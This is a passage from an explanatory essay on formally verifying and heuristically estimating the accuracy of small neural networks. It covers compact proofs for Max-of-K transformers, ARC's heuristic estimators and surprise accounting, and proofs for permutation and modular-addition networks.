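His reply is convincing where there is something left to discover, but in the Max-of-K networks there may be very little. Random matrices with entries of similar size give attention errors somewhat smaller than the real ones, so the real errors may stay small mainly because random terms tend to cancel. People can understand that explanation, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular set of weights. Asked how much of a proof deals with error terms, Gross answered "essentially all of it". In that case, grading an explanation by the length of its proof mostly measures how well it has been matched to the weights, and is a much weaker measure of its depth.

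If a network has no short explanation, a proof needs to be graded against something other than the true accuracy. Gross proposed using the best possible proof, but nobody knows what that is, even for Max-of-4. He also suggested looking at how proof length grows. Running a network on a dataset takes roughly as many operations as the number of parameters times the number of data points, and a very good explanation would reduce this to their sum. For Max-of-4, the sum is about 2^24. The subcubic proof already needs only 2^21 operations, because it counts sequences with a formula instead of going through them one by one. The sum makes more sense as a target for a dataset of text, which no formula can count.

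Any single grade also depends on how length is weighed against tightness. Filan suggested plotting the bound against the length and measuring how much of the area above the brute-force baseline the proofs fill. With the hand count of 2^40 operations for brute force, the three proofs on the frontier fill about 91% of that area on a linear length axis, but only about 70% on a logarithmic axis that starts at one run of the network. Almost all of the 91% comes from the cubic proof, which uses only the one fact about attending to a single token, so a high grade by this method wouldn't show much understanding.

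Gross said that, judged strictly by proofs, current interpretability work is "horrible", because the proofs either barely improve on brute force or have bounds that are barely better than vacuous. He doesn't think this settles how well the field is doing, since proofs test whether one can be certain that a network will never do something, and he thinks researchers are doing decently at the separate job of discovering structure. For large language models, he guesses, but hasn't tested, that only very simple facts would shorten a proof without ruining its bound, such as the network treating two capitalizations of a word alike.

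Filan also worried that an AI system might produce a short proof that teaches its reader nothing. Gross answered that the proof would at least establish that a compact explanation exists, which would then only have to be translated for people. That translation could take a lot of work. Even for Max-of-4, the shortest records run to about two million arithmetic steps, so a reader learns from the general argument instead. In this case, people wrote that argument from what they already knew about the network.

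## Estimating accuracy without a worst-case proof

The cubic proof certifies 95% accuracy for networks that answer 99.92% of inputs correctly. Two other methods can give estimates closer to the true accuracy, but without certainty. The first tests the network on random inputs. The second works from the weights, as a proof does, but treats the parts it leaves unexplained as independent instead of assuming that they combine in the worst possible way.

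### Testing on random inputs

If a network's accuracy is below 95%, the probability that it answers 270 independent random inputs correctly is less than

$$0.95^{270} \approx 10^{-6}$$

A tester who sees no mistakes in 270 runs can claim an accuracy of at least 95%, because a network below 95% would pass this test less than once in a million tries. A network with an accuracy of 99.92% would pass about 80% of the time.

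By the hand count of 67,584 operations per run, the test takes about 2^24 operations, half as many as the cubic proof. With the multiplied-out tables, it takes about 1.3 million, fewer than the subcubic proofs. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so 270 runs are also enough at K = 20.

A larger test that tolerates some errors gives a tighter figure and rarely fails a good network. With the tables, about 54,000 runs would take the same 2^25 operations as the cubic proof. An average network would get about 43 of them wrong, which supports a claim of 99.8% accuracy at the same confidence. For average accuracy on a known distribution, random testing beats every proof in the comparison except brute force, unless a one-in-a-million risk of a false claim is too high.

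The tester has to fix the rule in advance, because someone who draws a new set of 270 after every failure will eventually pass a bad network.

The claim also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, and it gives little information about rare inputs. A test of 270 inputs has only about a 4% chance of including a sequence containing only numbers from 0 to 6, the kind the networks copy least reliably. A network that failed on all such sequences would pass almost as often as one that didn't. Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives the general rule that we learn almost nothing from n random inputs about behaviour with a probability well below 1/n.

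In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that one of his two reasons for wanting proofs was the need to handle every edge case. At K = 4, the cubic proof gives a separate bound for each of its 6,301 groups of inputs, however rare the group. To make a separate 95% claim about every group, a tester would have to run the model 270 times in each large group and check every input in each small one. That would take about 834,000 runs, which is about 15 times the cubic proof's computation even with the tables.

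### ARC's objection to proofs

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to bound the worst case for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

Proving that such interactions don't matter often means proving a lack of structure, which is hard in mathematics generally. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though nearly everyone believes it. People usually argue for it by treating the digits as random, because nobody has found a pattern in them.

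ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It gives a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The guess is defeasible, meaning it may change when someone finds more structure. ARC hopes to make such guesses reliable by searching for structure thoroughly.

Assuming random entries gives an estimate of about 1.3 for the attention error of the network from seed 123, which is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than the recursive worst-case bound of 97. Gross and colleagues suggest "typical-case heuristic guarantees" as a way to avoid compounding errors, and Topos Institute lists heuristic arguments, sampling and further training as possible remedies for noise.

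### Wu's estimator for Max-of-K

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) presents an estimator of this kind for a Max-of-K transformer. Like the cubic proof, it treats each possible maximum separately and uses the same tables, but it approximates the error terms that the proof bounds.

The estimator describes each uncertain quantity by ten numbers, the averages of the lowest tenth of its values, the next tenth and so on. To combine two quantities, it calculates the result for all 100 pairs of these numbers as if the quantities were independent, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten. For each maximum, it works through the network in this order:

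1. For each query token, it takes the attention score of the maximum and the distribution of scores over the smaller tokens.
2. It turns the scores into attention shares, treating the other K − 1 tokens as independent draws. It then averages over query tokens.
3. It estimates each of the 64 logits by adding the contributions of the maximum, the other tokens and the direct path as if they were independent.
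4. It converts the logits into the probability that the network gives to the right answer.

The overall estimate is the average over all maxima, weighted by how often each one occurs.

In step 3, the estimator treats a smaller token's attention share as independent of what that token adds to the logits. They aren't independent, because both depend on which token it is. A proof that separated them would have to assume the worst pairing, which would give a bound of 0%, but an estimator can separate them because it averages over the pairings.

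Wu gives the running time as O(v³ + v² log K · b² log b), with b numbers per distribution and the width d growing in proportion to v. The v³ term comes from multiplying out the tables. A run took about three seconds on his computer.

Wu's figures aren't directly comparable with the proofs' bounds. His network takes ten tokens as input, and he measures "soft accuracy", the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer. He also allows only sequences of ten different tokens, which excludes just over half of all random sequences. The excluded sequences include some of the hardest for these networks, those with several copies of the token just below the maximum.

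The network's true soft accuracy was 0.99990 and the estimate was 0.99992. A guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.00010, so this result is weak evidence that the method is accurate. Wu therefore ran a harder test on 100 networks made by adding random noise to every weight. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten numbers to approximate each distribution always lowered the estimate, so part of the excess may come from using so few. He reports that he didn't use these results to adjust the method, which makes the agreement more credible.

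### Surprise accounting

Closeness to the true accuracy can't be the only test of an explanation, because an explanation could simply include the answer. ARC's alternative, surprise accounting, measures how surprising the network's behaviour remains once one has the explanation, and adds a charge for the explanation itself:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

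The unit is the bit, and an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The first part counts the free choices in the explanation, or the checks that passed for no apparent reason.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that reads eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations:

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
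|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four input pairs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR lowers the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to 0.415. The full pattern shows that one half of the circuit computes the negation of the other, so one of them is TRUE on every input, which makes their OR always TRUE.

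The two parts correspond to proof length and tightness. Both are in bits, so they can be added, which avoids having to decide how to weigh a proof's length against its bound. A natural point to stop looking for a better explanation is when the total is no more than the amount of optimization, in bits, that produced the behaviour.

Without an explanation, a Max-of-4 network leaves 6 bits of surprise for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about 100 million bits in total. The network has 8,320 weights of 32 bits each, so training can't have put more than 266,240 bits into them. A full explanation would have to bring the total surprise below that. Wu hasn't calculated the total for his estimator, but he strongly suspects that it exceeds this limit.

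### Estimates and sampling at equal compute

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) adopts a more practical standard, that an estimate from the weights should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The average of N random runs has a mean squared error equal to the variance of a single run divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that for every architecture, some estimator can match this error if it is also given a suitable explanation, roughly no longer than the list of weights. The estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, which rules out explanations that just contain the answer.

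The estimator also has to be "mechanistic". ARC doesn't define this formally, but roughly it means that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure rather than generalize from examples. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator uses 1 for those 100 inputs but keeps an average of 0 for the rest until someone explains why that average should be different.

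Judging roughly from Wu's figures for Max-of-10, sampling would have done better on the networks with added noise. An average error of 2.5 points is no better than the typical error of an estimate from 400 random runs, which take far less than three seconds on a network this small.

ARC's clearest success is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. It estimates the average output of networks with random weights over normally distributed inputs. The method tracks the means and covariances of the values in each layer, along with higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

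ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the same standard to tiny trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Network | Weights | Result against sampling at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 2 hidden layers | 196,608 | about 1,000 times better |
| Random, 4 hidden layers | 327,680 | 10 to 100 times better |
| Random, 8 hidden layers | 589,824 | worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |
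| Trained, sequences of 2 | 10 | much better |
| Trained, sequences of 3 | 32 | roughly equal |
| Trained, sequences of 10 | 432 | no competitive estimate |

The factors for the random networks, which are all 256 neurons wide, refer to mean squared error. They don't carry over to running time, because the current code spends most of its time on operations that hardly affect the count. Wu and colleagues also prove that the advantage grows in proportion to the width when the depth is fixed, but the proof covers only polynomial nonlinear functions and small target errors.

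For the network with 10 weights, a handful of operations gave an estimated error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC considers this network fully understood. It puts the total surprise of the explanation at about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network. For the network with 432 weights, ARC would regard merely matching sampling as a major breakthrough.

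A trained network can thus be far harder to estimate than a random one hundreds of times its size. Random weights nearly satisfy the assumption of no hidden structure, but training creates structure that an estimator has to account for. ARC has since opened a public contest with AIcrowd to improve the estimates, but it also uses random MLPs.

Estimates from the weights are most useful for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output of a four-layer random network exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs on random inputs. For probabilities around two in a million, where sampling is less accurate than guessing zero, their typical error was under 30%. ARC cares most about rare events because it wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

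The advantage is smaller on small language models. In Wu's thesis, using the models' internal activations to estimate the probability of rare outputs worked better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce those outputs, worked better still.

### When the assumption of independence fails

ARC gives an example of how structure helps with estimating the probability of rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Three million samples are enough to estimate this by estimating each condition separately, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occurred together, the separate estimates would be the same, while the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

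As an example, Wu's thesis estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids, which is about 7 × 10²¹. Treating all the row, column and box rules as independent gives 0.00003, which is obviously wrong. Applying the box rules exactly and treating the row and column rules as independent gives 15,218, which looks plausible but is still far too low.

The same thing could happen with the attention error in a Max-of-K network. An estimator that used only the sizes of the matrix entries and assumed random signs would give an error of about 1.3, even if the actual signs and order of the entries produced the worst-case error of 97.

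The main reason to keep proofs is that a poor account of the network visibly lowers the bound, while a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong and look no different from a good one. Sampling can expose the mistake when the event is common, as it did for Wu's noisy networks, but not when the event is too rare to sample, which is when heuristic estimates would be most useful.

ARC proposes looking for the missing structure during training. An algorithm would track training and build the explanation alongside the network, using about as much computation as the training itself. This would cover structure that training creates, including weights selected to be misleading. So far, ARC has reported only partial progress, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights.

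Independence can also fail in networks with no hidden structure. Wu and colleagues had to separately handle statistics in which the same neuron appears more than once, because these don't shrink as the network gets wider. Without that correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width, and the method did worse than sampling on wide networks. They knew to include the corrections because they had derived how the errors behave, so even this heuristic method depended on a proof about its errors.

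A post on using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers suggests proving that a network is highly accurate on a "typical set" of inputs, then using probability theory to bound how many inputs fall outside it. For example, a network that reads coin flips might work only when there are between 35 and 65 heads, but other counts come up just 0.17% of the time. The result would still be a proof, but it wouldn't need to show that the network is accurate on atypical inputs. The post applies the idea to a Max-of-K transformer.

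Gross doesn't accept that proofs can't scale, and told Filan that he hasn't yet hit anything that looks like a fundamental obstacle. He hopes to rearrange networks so that what now works on average works systematically and is easier to prove. The evidence from small trained networks doesn't yet favour ARC's side. The cubic proof certifies 95% accuracy for a network with 8,320 weights, while ARC's estimates don't yet match sampling for one with 432. The comparison is rough, because the Max-of-K network multiplies out into five tables, while ARC's network applies a nonlinear function at every step.

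## Whether the same trade appears in other small networks

Most networks contain MLP layers, unlike those trained on Max-of-K. These layers often use ReLU, a nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Three later projects tried compact proofs on networks with such layers. Gross worked on all three, so they are not independent tests of the method.

### Three accounts of the same permutation networks

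Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine permutations. Each input is a pair of permutations from S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The right answer is the permutation equivalent to applying the two in sequence. The networks have no attention heads. Each one looks up 128 numbers for each permutation, adds the two lists, applies ReLU and computes a logit for each of the 120 possible answers.

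Researchers had already published two explanations of such networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices with its ReLU layer and converts the result back into a permutation. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found instead that a neuron's weights are nearly constant on whole blocks of permutations, called cosets, such as the 24 that send object 1 to place 3. A typical neuron's two inputs then cancel if the combined permutation sends a certain object to a certain place. Otherwise, the neuron raises the logits of answers that send the object elsewhere.

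Wu and colleagues found a more specific structure behind both observations. In a typical case the matrices are 4 × 4, and they only shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and the 25 pairs together compute

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'} b^\top \rho(z)\, b'\; \mathrm{ReLU}\left[b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\right]$$

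where x and y are the inputs, z is a possible answer, ρ(x) is the matrix for x, and a is a fixed vector. Since ρ(x) and ρ(y) only reorder the five vectors, we can relabel b as ρ(x)b and b′ as ρ(y)⁻¹b′ without changing which pairs the sum covers. It becomes

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b'\; \mathrm{ReLU}\left[a^\top (b-b')\right]$$

The inputs x and y and the candidate answer z now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z is correct. The correct answer therefore leads the others by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so one run of the network gives that margin for all 14,400 pairs.

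### Two accounts turned into proofs of equal order

Wu and colleagues wrote one verifier for the coset account and one for their own. (They describe none for the matrix account, which doesn't explain how the ReLU layer multiplies matrices.) Both verifiers follow the same plan:

1. Build an idealized network that fits the account exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on the right answer's lead in the idealized network.
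3. For each pair of inputs, find an upper bound on how much of that lead the real network could lose.
4. Count the pairs where the lead is larger than the possible loss.

As with Max-of-K, a wrong account can only lower the bound.

For a group of n elements and a network of m neurons, brute force takes on the order of mn³ operations, because it computes n logits for each of n² pairs. Both verifiers take on the order of mn². In the third step, they save a factor of n by multiplying the length of the neuron activation vector by the length of the longest row of errors in the output weights, instead of computing each logit. They do something similar for errors in the input weights. Like the norm bounds for Max-of-K, this method does not account for how positive and negative errors cancel.

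| Proof | Order of cost | Average time | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | mn³ | 2.20 s | 100% |
| Coset account | mn² | not reported | 0% |
| Account with shuffled vectors | mn² | 0.75 s | 50.4% |

The more detailed account gives a much better bound than the coset account for the same order of computation. The coset verifier finds a positive lead in its idealized networks, but the possible loss is always larger than that lead. The coset account specifies when a neuron's inputs cancel, but not how strongly the neuron responds when they don't, so the verifier has to assume the worst case.

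With n = 120, the formula allows a saving of up to a factor of 120, but in measured time the verifier is only about three times as fast as brute force. Elapsed time is only a rough measure of the number of operations, and large matrix multiplications run very efficiently, which presumably favours brute force. The times also exclude the search for the account's details, which Wu and colleagues ran several times per network, keeping the version with the best bound.

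### A bound that is nearly all or nothing

The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. The proof certifies at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 networks fit their account, with an average bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7 is 50.4, the networks that don't fit add practically nothing to the overall average.

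In some of the networks that don't fit, the vector a differs from neuron to neuron. These networks also have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training ended in a poor solution. In other networks that don't fit, some of the pairs (b, b′) are missing. In both cases, relabelling the vectors changes the sum, so the verifier can't establish the lead on all inputs from a single run.

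For Max-of-K, a given strategy usually certifies similar shares of inputs on different networks, because it tests many groups of inputs separately and can fail on some groups but not others. Here every pair of inputs has the same lead in the idealized network, so a small change in the possible loss can change whether nearly all the pairs are certified.

How well the account fits also depends on the group. It fails for 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects. The proof still gives useful bounds for some networks trained on each group.

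The coset account had passed an earlier set of tests. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks, for example by swapping the two inputs' weights, and found effects consistent with cosets. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53, and all the effects went in the same direction. The coset account can't be right for those networks, because the group has no subgroups that could form the cosets it requires. The tests therefore didn't distinguish a right account from a wrong one. A high accuracy bound, by contrast, is strong evidence for an account. Wu and colleagues are more cautious about low bounds, since their coset proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

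They also tried two ways of adapting the accuracy proof to bound the loss, one of which was to reuse margins, as Gross and colleagues had suggested. Neither gave a meaningful bound.

### Reading a ReLU layer as an integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Attention is fixed at one half for every token, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons does most of the remaining computation. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, and the trained networks answer all of them correctly.

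A ReLU layer is hard to bound with little computation because it acts as a different table for each pattern of active neurons. Earlier work on these networks determined what the layer does by running it on every input, which takes on the order of 2^28 operations (3,481 × 512 × 128).

Yip and colleagues found a pattern in the weights that makes this unnecessary. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency k, so its input is close to a cosine wave with some phase φᵢ. Its output weights form another wave, with almost exactly twice that phase. The neurons that share a frequency add the following to the logit of answer c, up to a factor that depends only on a − b:

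$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi_i)$$

Here a and b are the two inputs, $w_i$ is the neuron's weight, and k includes a factor of 2π/59. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Each neuron therefore acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, with $w_i$ as its width, and the sum approximates the area:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

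The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the right answer.

The verifier then only has to bound the error of the rectangles. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2t at a distance t from a neuron's phase. Adding these maximum differences over all rectangles bounds the total error. The slope limit holds for every a, b and c, so one pass through the neurons covers all inputs. A second term accounts for the small mismatch between the output phases and twice the input phases.

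For the network that they examined most closely, the errors relative to the average size of the integral are:

| Frequency | True error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound of 1 would be no better than replacing the whole integral with zero. The bounds here are lower, but they are 11 to 16 times the true errors. Overlaps between the rectangles make the sum too large, and gaps make it too small. Neighbouring overlaps and gaps partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for the cancellation efficiently. Bounding the attention error in Max-of-K posed the same problem.

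These figures bound the error of part of the ReLU layer, and there is no accuracy bound yet. As a rough estimate, if the four frequencies had equal weight and each could add at most 1 to a logit, the right answer would lead the nearest wrong answer by about 2.1. On the same scale, the two logits could be wrong by a total of about 2.8 under these bounds. A proof that added up the four bounds would therefore give no accuracy guarantee, even though the true errors are small enough to allow one.

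The calculation also covers only the absolute-value half of ReLU, using the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The signal from this half nearly vanishes for some values of a − b, and weaker waves at twice the main frequency compensate. The calculation omits these waves, the biases and the paths around the layer, all of which a full proof would have to include. A full proof would also have to check that the real weights match the list of phases and widths, and no one has yet done this in linear time.

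The pattern holds for many of the 151 trained networks but not all. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output weights. These 100 networks contain 358 frequency groups, and in 295 of those groups the sum closely approximates the integral. The typical bound for those 295 groups is a little under half the bound given by replacing the integral with zero.

### An outline of an automatic proof

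Every proof so far required people to work out by hand how one kind of network operates. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. The main experiments use a crosscoder with 1,536 features on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories.

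The proof compares the model's activations after each layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. If $\varepsilon_l$ bounds the distance between the two after layer l, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

$K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The new error, $\delta_l$, is the difference between the layer's output on the reconstructed input and the crosscoder's prediction for the next layer. Errors from early layers can grow quickly. If every constant were 3, an initial error of 0.1 could reach 8.1 after four layers, even if no layer added new error.

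Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. The proof picks the feature with the largest effect on that neuron, calls it dominant, and treats the others as error. When feature i is dominant at neuron k, feature j adds

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{out},k}\rVert}{N}\,\left|u_j\, c_{kj}\right|$$

where $u_j$ is the strength of feature j, $c_{kj}$ is its effect on the neuron's input per unit of strength, $W_{\text{out},k}$ is the neuron's list of output weights, and N adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer. Feature i matters here only by being dominant. The measure is therefore large when a secondary feature strongly affects a neuron with large output weights.

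In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for about 30% of the total size of the features' effects on a neuron. Penalizing the other features during training raises this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, or to 80% with a 20% increase. The penalty changes only the explanation, whereas Gross's idea is to train the network itself further until its noise is easier to bound.

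No one has computed a full bound this way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the bounds within a single MLP layer as non-vacuous, but predicts that a bound for the whole model would be vacuous. Its treatment of attention is incomplete, and its treatment of layer normalization, which rescales activations between layers, has barely begun. The outlined method also bounds the loss only on a given dataset, with features supplied for each data point, unlike the Max-of-K proofs, which cover every possible input.

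### Certifying a circuit instead of an accuracy

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) automates a different kind of guarantee, one about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces the network's output when the remaining components have fixed values. Researchers usually test circuits on sampled inputs. This paper's method looks for a circuit whose output provably stays within a chosen distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a given image.

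The method places a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feeds both the same input, and uses an existing verification program to check whether their outputs can differ by more than the allowed distance. The simplest algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. A related guarantee keeps the input fixed but lets the removed components take any values they could have on inputs in the region.

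They also prove that circuits can be minimal in several senses. The differences matter because removing any one component can break a circuit that would still work with two removed. Suppose three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the circuit combines them by exclusive or. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that works.

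On image-recognition networks, Hadad and colleagues report that circuits found by sampling stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input, while their own circuits come with a proof that they keep matching it. A circuit that agrees with a network also reproduces its mistakes, so this proof gives no information about accuracy. It corresponds to the third step of the permutation proofs, which limits the distance between a real network and a simpler one. Bounding accuracy would also require proving that the circuit gives right answers by a large enough margin, and covering every input with regions where the proofs hold.

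### The missing frontier

As in the Max-of-K result, a more detailed account of the permutation networks gives a tighter bound for a similar amount of computation. There is much less evidence on how tightness falls as proofs get shorter, because Wu and colleagues compare only brute force and proofs of order mn². They also derive a looser bound on the distance between the real and idealized networks, which takes order mn operations to compute, but they report no accuracy bounds from it. Computing those would show whether the further saving lowers the accuracy bound by a few points or makes it useless.

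On these tasks, even a full set of strategies couldn't reproduce the largest saving in Max-of-K. The computation needed for brute force in Max-of-K grows exponentially with input length, but the permutation and addition networks always take two inputs. For permutations, going from order mn³ to mn² reduces computation by a factor of about n at most, and brute force already finishes in a few seconds. A closer test would be a network that combines a long sequence of permutations, because the number of possible inputs would grow exponentially with the sequence's length and a proof would have to control the errors at every step.
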